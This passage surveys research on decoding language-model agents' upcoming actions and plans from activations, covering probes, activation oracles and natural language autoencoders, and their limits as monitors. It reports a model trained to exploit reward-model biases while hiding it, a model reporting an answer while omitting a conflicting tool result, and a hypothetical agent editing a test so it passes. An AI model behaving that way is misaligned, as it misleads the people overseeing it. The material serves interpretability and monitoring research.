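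They measure the probe by AUROC, the probability that it scores a random task that needs a tool higher than a random task that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and the probe's AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96 across six models. It also did well within each difficulty level, so it was not just separating easy tasks from hard ones.

However, the label describes what the model can do, which may differ from what it will do. Qwen3-1.7B made 864 tool calls on 750 easy tasks, most of which it could have solved directly. A probe that correctly classified these tasks as "no tool needed" would often have been wrong about the next action. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) therefore trains a separate probe on whether the model calls a tool. Over broad regions of nearly every model, that probe reached a Matthews correlation of at least 0.4, on a scale where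 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe does predict an action, but only with moderate accuracy and only for a single decision.

A probe does not necessarily predict more steps when the task is longer. Three of Sun and colleagues' environments require a chain of three calls, each using the result of the one before. The probe still did well there, with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.97, but it gave one answer for the whole chain and did not predict what the second call would be.

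### Which tool comes next

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, decode the name of the tool a model will call. They compute a vector for each tool by averaging the activations at the last prompt token over two or three requests that need it. They then match a new request to the tool whose vector is closest in direction to the request's own activations. Adding a tool takes only a few more example requests, so a growing list is easier to handle than it would be with a trained classifier.

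Decoding the tool from the activations this way is weak evidence that the model has decided to call it. A sentence encoder, a separate model that received only the text of the request, identified the tool about as well, so the activations may just reflect that the request is about the weather. The Sokoban probes, by contrast, far outscored probes on the raw board.

Steering provides better evidence that the vectors capture part of the model's choice of tool. Wu and colleagues subtracted one tool's vector from another's and added 0.7 times the difference to the activation before the model wrote the tool's name. Across eight models, this switched the call to the intended tool in 56% to 78% of 210 pairs, while random vectors switched at most three pairs. In the middle layers of the three models they examined closely, the difference vector also worked better than a vector that only raised the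 score of the tool's name.

With 150 tools instead of 15, the success rate on those three models fell from 63–75% to 20–25%. Most of the failed calls began with the right word but ended as another tool. A researcher may regard a tool's name as one action, but the model writes it as several tokens. The edit at the last layer changes only the first token, so it can't turn `get_weather` into `get_news`.

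Steering also never switched between tools with nearly synonymous names, such as `send_email` and `send_message`, or between the sampled pairs of real APIs from the same domain. It also failed to control an argument's value. In the date-parser example, the method might distinguish searching from running the tests, but there is no evidence that it could distinguish reading `dates.py` from reading `calendar.py`.

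These results concern only the next call in a single exchange. In a small test on 20 airline customer-service tasks, Wu and colleagues replaced each of the model's tool calls with the tool they had decoded. The effect on success rates ranged from a drop of 30 percentage points to a gain of 5, depending on the model.

Getting the first decision right may not help with the second, either. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of three decisions: call a tool, ask the user for missing information, or decline because no tool fits. On Qwen3-8B, one steering method produced the right decision in 42.0% of cases, slightly more than the 40.5% with a written instruction. But on the follow-up measure, the steered model scored only 16.25%, against 24.5% with the instruction.

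Probes can also detect errors in a call after the model has written it. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 750 tool-calling examples each and sorted the results into correct calls and six kinds of error, such as a missing argument or a plausible but wrong value. They trained linear probes on the last token of each finished call. For most of the models that called tools reliably, the AUROC was above 0.80, and probes trained on some kinds of error often recognised others. Such probes are useful for stopping a bad call before the program runs it, because a wrong value of the right type passes most automatic checks. They do not forecast the call, since they are applied only after it is complete.

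### Links between calls

A plan includes links between actions, because later actions use the results of earlier ones. Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, tried to decode these links. Their agent, Qwen3-32B, handled requests for a simulated shop. If one call returned a user's ID and a later call contained that ID, they recorded a link. The only labels are "linked" and "not linked", so they work for any number of tools and any arguments.

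The probe receives the activations from both calls. On 1,129 pairs of calls, it reached an AUROC of 0.869. The order of the calls alone gave 0.792, because neighbouring calls are often linked, and adding the tools' names raised this to 0.823. The activations therefore improve on these baselines, but by much less than they improve on chance. The probe's advantage over order alone was larger for indirect links, which run through at least one intermediate call (0.986 against 0.823).

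The probe can't predict what the agent will do next, because it needs the activations from the later call. To forecast, it would have to predict from the earlier call alone whether any future call will use its result. Sun and Kazakov report that using only one of the two calls, or only one layer, lowers the score by 0.03 to 0.08. At worst, that removes the probe's whole advantage over predicting from the order of the calls. They also copied activations between runs, which slightly shifted the probe's later outputs but never changed the agent's next call.

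### Predicting that a run will fail

The probes that look furthest ahead predict only whether the agent will succeed. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, had three small models play a crafting game and shop in a simulated store, with 800 runs for each combination of model and environment. After each round, a linear probe at the last token of the agent's action estimated the chance of failure. In the first round, predictions from the agent's visible behaviour were barely better than chance, but the probes already did as well as the behavioural predictions did at their best. Stopping the runs predicted to fail cut the generated text by up to 60.2%, with a target of letting 90% of the runs that would have succeeded finish.

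It would be natural to conclude that the agent's first activations reveal a bad plan. They may only reveal a hard task. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, illustrate this with two programming tasks that the same agent attempted ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other once. Now give every run of the first task a failure score of 0.1 and every run of the second a score of 0.9, without looking at any of the runs. There are 100 ways to pair a failed run with a successful one. The scores rank 81 pairs correctly and one wrongly, and the 18 pairs from within a task are ties, which count as half. The AUROC is therefore

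(81 + 18/2) / 100 = 0.90

even though the scores contain nothing about why one attempt at a task fails and another succeeds.

In the larger collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, more than 99.9% of the pairs behind such scores come from different tasks or different models. A predictor that used only past failure rates scored 0.945. When they compared only runs of the same task by the same model, early predictors scored between 0.50 and 0.55. Probes on activations were also weak early on in an experiment on the recordings from *Latent Programming Horizons*, although the experiment could have missed a very small effect. On one collection of coding runs, the within-task score of a predictor based on behaviour rose from 0.517 after two turns to 0.653 after twenty, but on another it stayed at chance. *Last Step Matters* (2026), which tracks the uncertainty of agents doing long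 research tasks, similarly finds that successful and failed runs separate mainly near the end.

These results don't refute Ruan and colleagues, who used different tasks and smaller models. Weaker agents also gave clearer signals in the larger study. Ruan and colleagues tested each probe on tasks it had not been trained on, so it could not have relied on memorising which tasks are hard, but it could still have detected that a new task looked hard. They ran every task four or eight times, so their data would allow the stricter comparison. The reduction in text is useful whichever explanation is right.

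A plan decoder for a coding agent has the same weakness. If the request is to fix the date parser, anyone can predict from the request alone that the agent will open `dates.py`. To show that the activations hold the agent's plan, a researcher should run the same task many times and test whether the decoder can predict, before the runs diverge, which ones will change the parser and which will change the test instead. None of the studies of tool calls or upcoming failure decodes an ordered sequence of future actions, so none has tested a whole plan this way.

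### Reading the plan the agent writes

Coding agents often write down what they intend to do, which might make decoding seem unnecessary. Unlike the Sokoban network, a language model can write "next, check how the parser handles spaces", stop tracking that step internally, and recover it later by rereading the sentence.

Written reasoning makes activations harder to interpret. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language-model agent had to act without written reasoning, so that it couldn't move the information the probe was meant to detect into the text. This made the measurement cleaner, but most agents in use do reason in writing. When they do, the activations just before an action may hold little information beyond that action, as Arghal and colleagues suggested for the grid agent.

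Whether written reasoning can replace the decoder depends on how well it matches what the agent does next, and the evidence on this is mixed. In the follow-up to the grid experiment, the agent's move mostly followed the written reasoning, even when the prompt came from a different decision.

Sun and colleagues found the opposite in two Llama models. When told to consider whether they needed a tool before acting, the models often announced a tool call and then never made a valid one. On 450 tasks that required three chained calls, Llama-3.3-70B made none. Its accuracy on single-call tasks fell from 83.1% to 47.9%, and that of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. This looks more like trouble with the format of a call than a concealed intention, because the models called tools again when the researchers began the call for them. Still, anyone using the written plans to predict the models' actions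 would have predicted tool calls that the models didn't make.

Another of their experiments tests the link between text and action more directly. They replaced the model's own assessment with a sentence chosen by the probe, placed at the start of the response, which said either that the model could manage without a tool or that it needed one. When they varied the threshold so that the "no tool" sentence appeared more often, tool calls by Qwen3-4B fell from 2,216 to 657. Those by Llama-3.3-70B fell only from 2,976 to 2,804, so the statement in its own response had little effect on whether it called a tool. The researchers supplied these sentences, and a model's own reasoning might affect its actions differently. Still, how closely actions follow the text evidently has to be measured for each model.

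The probe was also more accurate than the models' written assessments at judging whether a tool was needed. But reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B from 41.3% to 60.6% on the three-call chains when the prompt described tools as expensive, so Sun and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning is largely superficial is too strong as a general claim.

### Long written plans in Sokoban

A written plan can accurately reflect what a model intends to do and still be wrong. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a version of Sokoban with almost nothing to plan. Each level is a straight corridor with the player at one end, the target at the other and one box in between, so the player only has to keep walking in the same direction. The models had to write the complete list of moves without seeing the board change, and only the exact list counted as correct.

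The researchers tested DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B, all reasoning models from 2025, on corridors of 5 to 100 squares in four orientations. Performance declined once a solution took more than about 25 moves, and on the longest corridors the models failed almost completely. Monti and colleagues mainly blame counting. If a model has a small probability *p* of losing count at each square, its chance of getting a corridor of length *ℓ* right is about

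(1 − *p*)<sup>*ℓ*</sup>

If *p* is 2%, an arbitrary figure, the formula gives 60% for 25 squares, 36% for 50 and 13% for 100. It doesn't explain why GPT-5-mini did unusually well at around 50 squares. The model may have memorised something similar.

Giving GPT-5-mini an external solver helped only modestly, although it should have removed any difficulty with planning. The model had to describe the corridor in a formal language, and a standard planning program then found the moves. The descriptions were nearly always valid, but many gave the wrong corridor length.

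The result provides little evidence about whether these models can plan, because a corridor offers no choices. It also doesn't show how they would perform as agents, because a model that received the new board after every move could stop when the box reached the target, without counting the squares.

The benchmark shows how much the unit of action matters for plan decoding. Suppose a model writes 36 moves to the right where 38 are needed, but pushes the box all the way when it plays one move at a time. Its written plan is wrong as a list of moves but right as the single step "push the box to the target". A decoder trained on the written lists would learn the counting mistakes along with the plan.

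### What written plans can supply

The most practical use of a written plan is as a source of labels. If the coding agent writes "reproduce the failure, find the cause, fix the parser, run all the tests", it has divided the job into steps, so the researcher doesn't have to invent a list. People or another language model can group different wordings of the same step. A researcher could then train a probe on the activations at the end of the user's request, before the agent has written anything, to predict which steps the plan will contain.

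The probe's timing is essential because once the plan is in the prompt, the probe may only recover what the agent has already written. A second decoder that receives only the text can check for this. If it predicts the next five calls as well as the decoder that reads activations, the activations have added nothing to the prediction.

Researchers can also test a decoded plan by looking at cases where it differs from the written one. Suppose the agent writes that it will fix the parser, while a probe trained on past behaviour predicts that it will edit the test to make it pass. The agent's next edit shows which prediction was right. Over many such cases, researchers can find out whether the activations predict departures from the written plan. Cases where the two plans agree are less informative, because the probe might only be tracking the text.

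A probe trained on labels from written plans learns to predict only what the agent will write. If the agent regularly omits a step from its plans, such as deleting a log file, the labels omit it too, and a probe that reproduced them perfectly would never report it. Training a probe to detect that step requires recordings of what the agent did, including enough runs in which it deleted the file without mentioning it.

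## Decoders that describe activations in words

A decoder that outputs sentences doesn't need a list of classes. It can name `dates.py` in one project and another file in the next, or describe a step that nobody thought to label. Some of these decoders write out the text a model is about to produce, some answer questions about activations, and some describe an activation without being given a question. All of them use a language model to produce the words, and language models are good at guessing what comes next, so a correct description of an agent's next steps may be the decoder's own guess rather than something it read from the activation.

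### Writing out the next paragraph

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, tried to decode a paragraph before the model had written any of it. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and read its residual stream at the blank line between two paragraphs. They compared two decoders:

- **Continuation ParaScope** needs no training. The researchers gave a fresh copy of the model a prompt that contained only a blank line, replaced the activations there with the saved ones, and let the copy write up to 128 tokens. The copy received none of the original text, so anything it wrote about the topic came from the saved activations.
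- **TAE ParaScope** relies on SONAR, an existing text autoencoder that compresses a passage into 1,024 numbers and can turn such numbers back into text. A linear map predicts the SONAR vector of the next paragraph from the residual stream, and SONAR writes it out.

The training labels were paragraphs that the model itself went on to write, so they came from its own future, as in Sokoban.

The researchers scored the decoders by the similarity between the decoded paragraph and the original, where 1 is a perfect match. The continuation method averaged 0.43 and the SONAR method 0.55. A model that received only a blank prompt scored 0.20, and one that received the first five tokens of the real paragraph scored 0.50. The claim that the decoders reach five or more tokens ahead is based on this last comparison. It means that their text is about as similar to the real paragraph as a guess from its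 first five tokens, which often name the subject. It doesn't mean that the decoders recover those five tokens.

A language model graded the paragraphs from both decoders against the originals. It judged 76% of the SONAR method's paragraphs to be at least in a related field, compared with 43% for the continuation method. But the continuation method's paragraphs more often shared details with some supporting facts (15%, compared with 3% for the SONAR method).

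Pochinkov and colleagues also tried to decode an outline of the whole document from the newline after the user's prompt. This is the closest they came to decoding a plan with several steps, and the results were weak. The decoded outline matched the document's subject at least moderately in 54% of cases but shared even minimal details in only 24%.

They suspect that the model doesn't plan that far ahead, partly because of an experiment with a larger model, Gemma-2-9B, on pairs of paragraphs about unrelated topics. The average similarity between the decoded text and the second topic was 0.12 for tokens just before the blank line and 0.48 for the blank line itself. A model gains little by planning earlier if the prompt names the second topic, because attention can retrieve the topic when it is needed.

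The prompts make it hard to say how much of this is planning. They typically specified a document's title and listed its topics, so a reader of the prompt could often guess what a paragraph would be about. When the same model received all the preceding text and wrote the paragraph again, it scored 0.82, well above either decoder. Pochinkov and colleagues treat this score as the target, but it also shows that the preceding text predicts the next paragraph better than their decoded activations do.

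They define planning as having decodable information about later content, and they acknowledge that a complex probe could infer plans that aren't there. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) argues that this definition is too weak, because a probe could probably predict many future tokens of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6.

The method also depends on text being divided into paragraphs. Pochinkov and colleagues say it doesn't extend cleanly to mathematics or code, and a blank line in a coding agent's output doesn't necessarily separate one action from the next.

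### Asking about an activation

An activation oracle lets the researcher choose what to ask. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of language models to answer questions about the original models' activations. The oracle's prompt contains a layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether the text has a positive sentiment. Early in the oracle's computation, a program adds a saved activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at each placeholder, after rescaling *v* to the same length as *h*:

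*h′* = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

The oracle then writes its answer as ordinary text. Karvonen and colleagues trained it on about a million examples of three kinds:

1. Questions about a model's system prompt, the standing instructions that might tell it to talk like a pirate.
2. Yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, such as whether a statement is true.
3. Requests to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations.

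The third task resembles plan decoding, but its text came from existing documents and conversations, so the model under study did not choose the "next" tokens. An oracle does well on this task if it guesses a likely continuation, whether or not the activations contain a plan.

Most of the evaluations tested whether the oracle could recover information that a model didn't reveal. In one, researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B to help users guess a word without ever writing it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another, a larger Llama model followed a coded instruction without revealing it, and the oracle identified the instruction in 59% of cases, against 52%. A third test used models fine-tuned on biographies of invented people. Given activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name, oracles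 for the open models got about 14% of the person's attributes right, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%.

The secret-word and biography tests show that an oracle can read information that isn't in the prompt. But fine-tuning had put these facts into the models' weights, where they stay the same from one prompt to the next, whereas a plan depends on the task. None of these tests involved asking an oracle for a plan.

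### Blind spots and false confidence

The released oracles proved hard to use outside such tests. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) found that the oracles' answers were often too vague to disprove, and confidently false when the oracles were pressed for specifics. They attribute many apparent successes to text inversion, in which the oracle recovers the text near the activation and paraphrases it. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) trained oracles on text that the target model had written and chose tasks that text inversion wouldn't solve. This only modestly reduced vagueness and false answers.

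Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that an oracle trained on a fine-tuned model's activations can be worse at reading that model than an oracle trained on the original. This is a problem for plan decoding, because training an oracle on the agent's own activations is an obvious way to build a decoder. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to give hints about a secret word and trained a separate oracle on each copy. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model recovered the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a copy with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a copy with the same secret.

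A linear probe on these oracles' own activations could identify the word, so the information was still inside them. Undoing the oracle's fine-tuning in its middle layers also made it more likely to output the word. The effect was smaller for copies that had learned to refuse questions about the secret. An oracle could similarly fail to report a habit that an agent shows in every run. Training the oracle on an earlier version of the agent might avoid this, if a version without the habit exists.

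An oracle's stated confidence doesn't help identify its errors. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles on the secret-word game with 6,000 samples per method. The last two columns below show how well two measures of confidence separate right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC (0.5 is chance).

| Oracle | Correct, free text | Correct, choosing from 20 words | Confidence the oracle states | Agreement among 20 samples |
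|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 64.6% | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.4% | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.7% | 59.0% | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.3% | 55.0% | 0.53 | 0.89 |

The confidence score in the Gemma-2-9B oracle's output was 100 on nearly every sample. Asking the same question 20 times and counting how often the most common answer came up gave a much better measure of confidence.

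The most accurate method was to score each of the 20 possible words and choose the highest-scoring one. Almost all the wrong free-text answers contained none of the 20 words, and many were generic words such as "secret" or "password". The oracles' free-text answers left out information that scoring a list of options recovered. This is a problem for plan decoding, because a decoder that writes sentences was meant to work without a list.

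A partial solution is to have a language model write a few candidate plans for each task and then score them with the oracle, so the researcher doesn't need a universal list of actions. But the scoring always ranks some candidate first, even when the agent's real plan isn't among them.

### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs neither questions nor labelled answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), from Anthropic, introduced the method. An NLA uses two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer describes a single activation in words, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions,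 while the reconstructor trains on the verbalizer's current descriptions.

The reconstruction score is the fraction of variance explained:

score = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h* is the real activation, *ĥ* is the rebuilt one and *h̄* is the average activation. A score of 0 means that the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The NLAs in the paper reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

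An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense when given an activation, so the researchers first trained it on examples written by Claude Opus 4.5. They gave Opus the beginning of a text and asked which features a language model would use to predict what came next. This training brought the score to about 0.3 to 0.4. It also taught the verbalizer to write about likely continuations, which Opus had inferred from the text without access to activations.

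The paper's main planning example is a rhyme. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They ran the NLA on the newline after the first line, before the model had written any of the second. The description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit and included several possible endings, such as "Because he was a greedy rabbit". The final word was correct, but the suggested lines differed from the one the model wrote.

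Many people who read about a carrot and the words "grab it" would also think of a rabbit. To check that the activation mattered, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the results as a steering vector at the newline. When the steering was strong enough, the "rabbit" endings disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense. Any plan it changed was for a single word, and the researchers note that the vector might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely.

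### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help find out why a model misbehaves. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers had then trained it to exploit 47 of these supposed biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so.

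The auditor, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could question the target and use different sets of tools. It won if its report identified the underlying cause of the target's odd behaviours rather than just listing them. The cause was that the target knew about the biases and was exploiting them.

With an NLA, the auditor sometimes won without any access to the target's training data. A commentary by Dubach puts the success rate at 12 to 15%, four to five times the baseline, which implies a baseline of about 3%. Sparse autoencoders didn't help. But when the auditor could search the documents from the first stage of training, it often found the invented documents almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing. NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the auditor found.

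A success rate of 12 to 15% can be useful in an investigation, where an auditor can follow up a lead by other means, but it would be poor for a monitor that has to catch each bad plan as it arises. The verbalizer also started as a copy of the target, so its own weights already contained traces of the invented documents. That is fine for an audit, which is meant to uncover what the model has learned. But a plan decoder has to report what is in one particular activation, and knowledge in its own weights can distort that report.

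### Invented details and high costs

NLA descriptions often contain false details. One description wrongly stated that a passage about Korean historical records mentioned a specific chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and that claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes.

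This advice is hard to apply to plans, because plans for the same task often share a theme. "Fix the date parser" and "change the test so that the date parser passes" differ only in the detail a safety researcher would want to know.

Several groups have tried to reduce the errors. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final stage of training in which a language model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. The descriptions became substantially more accurate, but they became vague when the rewards were used throughout a long training run. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained the verbalizer against the whole range of activations compatible with a description instead of a single reconstruction. With this method, false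 claims increased less during training.

Long agent runs also require a lot of compute to decode. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider transcripts longer than that impractical to cover in full. Reinforcement learning alone for the Gemma-3-27B NLA took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. An activation oracle takes much less compute to train, about 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B, and a single answer can cover many activations.

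Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce the computation needed to run NLAs by averaging activations over windows of up to 256 tokens and describing each average. This helped reveal when a model was making up facts, as long as the window didn't extend far beyond the made-up passage. But it made a secret word harder to recover, because information about the word was concentrated at the start of the model's reply. If a model forms its plan at a single boundary token, as the ParaScopes results suggest for paragraphs, averaging would dilute the plan in the same way.

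### A plan or a good guess

In the date-parser example, an oracle that reads the activation at the end of the request might correctly list the agent's next steps. The activation may have contained this plan, or only the request, from which the oracle inferred the steps.

Limiting the decoder's size would limit how much it can work out, but a small decoder may also miss a real plan. In the grid experiment, Arghal and colleagues got better results from a two-layer decoder than from a four-layer one, so a bigger decoder does not always predict more. A language model used as a decoder is far too large for its size to be a safeguard.

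A more direct control is to give a language model the input text instead of the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) did this on datasets that earlier work had used to evaluate such decoders, and the results were as good as the decoders' or better. In the paper's second control, one model reconstructs the input text from the activation, and another answers from the reconstruction. If these answers are as good as the decoder's, the decoder may only have recovered the input.

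The text-only control needs a strong reader. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a writer's age group, native language or historical period, and it was more accurate with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone. A control that used only a weak reader like Qwen3-8B would have made the decoder look more necessary than it was.

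If a method that reads only the text did as well as one that reads the activations, that wouldn't prove that the agent has no plan. A sensible agent's plan is often easy to guess, and both methods would then get it right.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran a demanding version of this comparison. They looked for surprising behaviour in language models and tested which prompt edits changed it. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function whose parameters were called `max` and `min`, and renaming them `a` and `b` cut the error from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30. An AI agent then had to predict the effects of such edits, and it did no better with an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder than with the transcript alone. The tools usually described both the edited feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but an NLA's output explicitly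 stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed it.

Most of these cases were ordinary chat responses, so the result is weak evidence about long agent runs. Still, one reason to decode a plan is to learn what the agent would do if something changed, for example if a test unexpectedly failed. The tools didn't help with that kind of question here.

The best way to rule out that a decoder is guessing the plan from the text is to make the plan impossible to infer from the text. The secret-word game does this for a single word. For plans, researchers could fine-tune an agent to follow an arbitrary rule, such as running the tests before editing if the file name has an even number of letters and after editing if it has an odd number. A decoder that had not been given the rule would have to read the order of steps from the activations, while a reader with only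 the text could only guess. None of the papers on these three designs reports a test like this.

Running the same request many times has limited use. Until the model writes something, every run has the same text and therefore essentially the same activations, so no decoder can tell the runs apart. Once the texts differ, the text-only reader has to receive the new text too.

### Why reconstruction doesn't settle it

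An NLA has a built-in check that the other two designs lack, because its description has to be good enough to rebuild the activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this is the wrong test, because a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Suppose the activation at the newline encoded only a comic poem about a carrot. The description "The next line will end in rabbit" could still help the reconstructor, because it suggests that kind of poem.

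Experiments support the argument. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), true descriptions beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but beat fluent versions of the same descriptions with one, two or four false claims only 56 to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed individual claims in the output of a released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B and found that the reconstruction detectably depended on only about 2% of the specific claims. That figure is a lower bound because the test misses some real dependence, but if the score barely changes when a detail is changed, it can't confirm that the detail is right.

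The quality of the reconstruction depends somewhat on whether the description's claims are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though the difference was too noisy to check individual claims. A score of 0.7 also leaves 30% of the variation unexplained, so if a plan accounted for 2% (an arbitrary figure), the description could omit it or get it wrong without much effect on the score.

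A better reconstruction score doesn't necessarily mean a better account of the model's reasoning. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B answer mathematics problems immediately and checked whether NLA descriptions mentioned a plausible solution method. The descriptions did so more often early in training and less often as it continued, even while reconstruction kept improving. The researchers suggest that the verbalizer drops information that contributes little to reconstruction.

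Dingeto proposes changing the model under study instead. Extra training keeps chosen content readable by a linear probe, which can then be used to check what the verbalizer writes. On a small language model, the probe separated true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the extra training. But someone has to choose the content in advance, so the check is again limited to a fixed list.

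### What the decoders have shown about agents

None of the papers that introduced ParaScopes, Activation Oracles and NLAs shows its decoder recovering a multi-step action plan from an agent. Their tests concern paragraphs, outlines, secrets, motives and single words. The NLA paper comes closest to studying agents, since its decoder describes what a model represents at particular moments while the model uses tools or writes code.

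In one of these cases, a user gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and a separate method that traces which features influence an answer supported this. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore think that the model registered the conflict as it answered and hadn't planned to deceive. The timing supports this, but an NLA can omit what an activation contains, so the lack of references to deception in earlier descriptions doesn't rule out a plan.

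## Scoring a decoded plan when no correct plan is known

Suppose a decoder reads the activations of the agent fixing the date parser and writes out a plan: run the tests, search for `parse_date`, open `dates.py`, strip the space, run the tests again. A researcher needs a reference plan to check it against. The agent's recorded moves worked well enough for Sokoban, as did the published solution for chess. A coding agent has at least four possible reference plans, and the same decoded plan can score well against one and badly against another.

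### Four reference plans

| Reference plan | What a high score shows | What open-ended tasks lack |
|---|---|---|
| A solver's best plan | The agent's plan is good and the decoder reads it correctly | A solver, since no program can compute the best way to fix an arbitrary bug |
| The best plan given the agent's beliefs | The agent's plan is sensible for what it knows, and the decoder reads it correctly | A solver, and a reliable way to read the beliefs |
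| What the agent does later | The decoder predicts behaviour | A single future, since the agent may act differently in each run |
| A plan that researchers planted | The decoder can recover that plan | Any guarantee that the agent's own plans look the same inside the network |

*Bellman Language Models* (2026) illustrates how far apart these standards can be. Its simulated coding agent has 46 reachable states and some hidden variables, few enough that the expected time per task can be computed for any way of choosing moves. A controller that knows the hidden variables needs 18.8 minutes. One that must estimate them from what it has seen needs about 27.9, and a fixed table of best moves that doesn't track them needs 29.9. A language model that reasoned about each move needed 32.2 minutes and chose the table's move in 59% of states.

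A decoder that read this model's choices perfectly would therefore disagree with the table in 41% of states. The model took only about 8% longer than the table, so many of those disagreements must have added little time or come up rarely. A mismatch with a solver's plan doesn't necessarily mean that the decoder is wrong or that the agent made a serious mistake. This world also had a solver only because its list of states was complete by design, and no real code repository has such a list.

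The gap between 18.8 and 27.9 minutes is the reason to base the reference plan on the agent's beliefs. No available move reveals the missing information, so it would be unfair to call the slower plan bad. But the researcher must first decode those beliefs, as Arghal and colleagues did with their maps, and any error in the decoding carries over into the reference plan.

Researchers can avoid the need for a solver by planting a plan in the model, either through training, as in the secret-word experiments, or through instruction. But an instructed plan can also be recovered by reading the prompt, and it may lose its influence quickly. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B do household tasks in a text game and interrupted each run to ask for a step-by-step plan. They then gave the model two versions of the same history, with and without that exchange, and compared its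 activations before each action. The cosine distance between the activations (one minus their cosine similarity, so 0 means they point in the same direction) averaged 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second.

The drop doesn't prove that the model abandoned the plan, because the two histories differ in length and the agent's later remarks, which appear in both, can repeat parts of the plan. In a smaller test with Qwen3-32B, the difference grew over time. Still, in 31 runs a language-model judge scored the agent below 0.5 for keeping to its own plan, so researchers can't assume a planted plan is still the right reference several actions later.

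### When a tool result changes the plan

If the decoder is right in the date parser example, the agent's activations at the end of the request hold exactly the five steps the decoder reported. The agent then runs the tests, and the output shows that the parser is fine and that the failure comes from an outdated date library.

| Step | Decoded plan | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | run the tests | runs the tests |
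| 2 | search for `parse_date` | reads the list of installed packages |
| 3 | open `dates.py` | updates the date library |
| 4 | strip the space | runs the tests |
| 5 | run the tests | finishes |

When the decoder is scored against later behaviour, it gets one action out of five right, and its prefix accuracy is zero from the second action on. Another decoder might have learned that date failures in this project usually come from old libraries. It could get all five right with a plan that was never in the activations, and the researcher would pick the wrong decoder.

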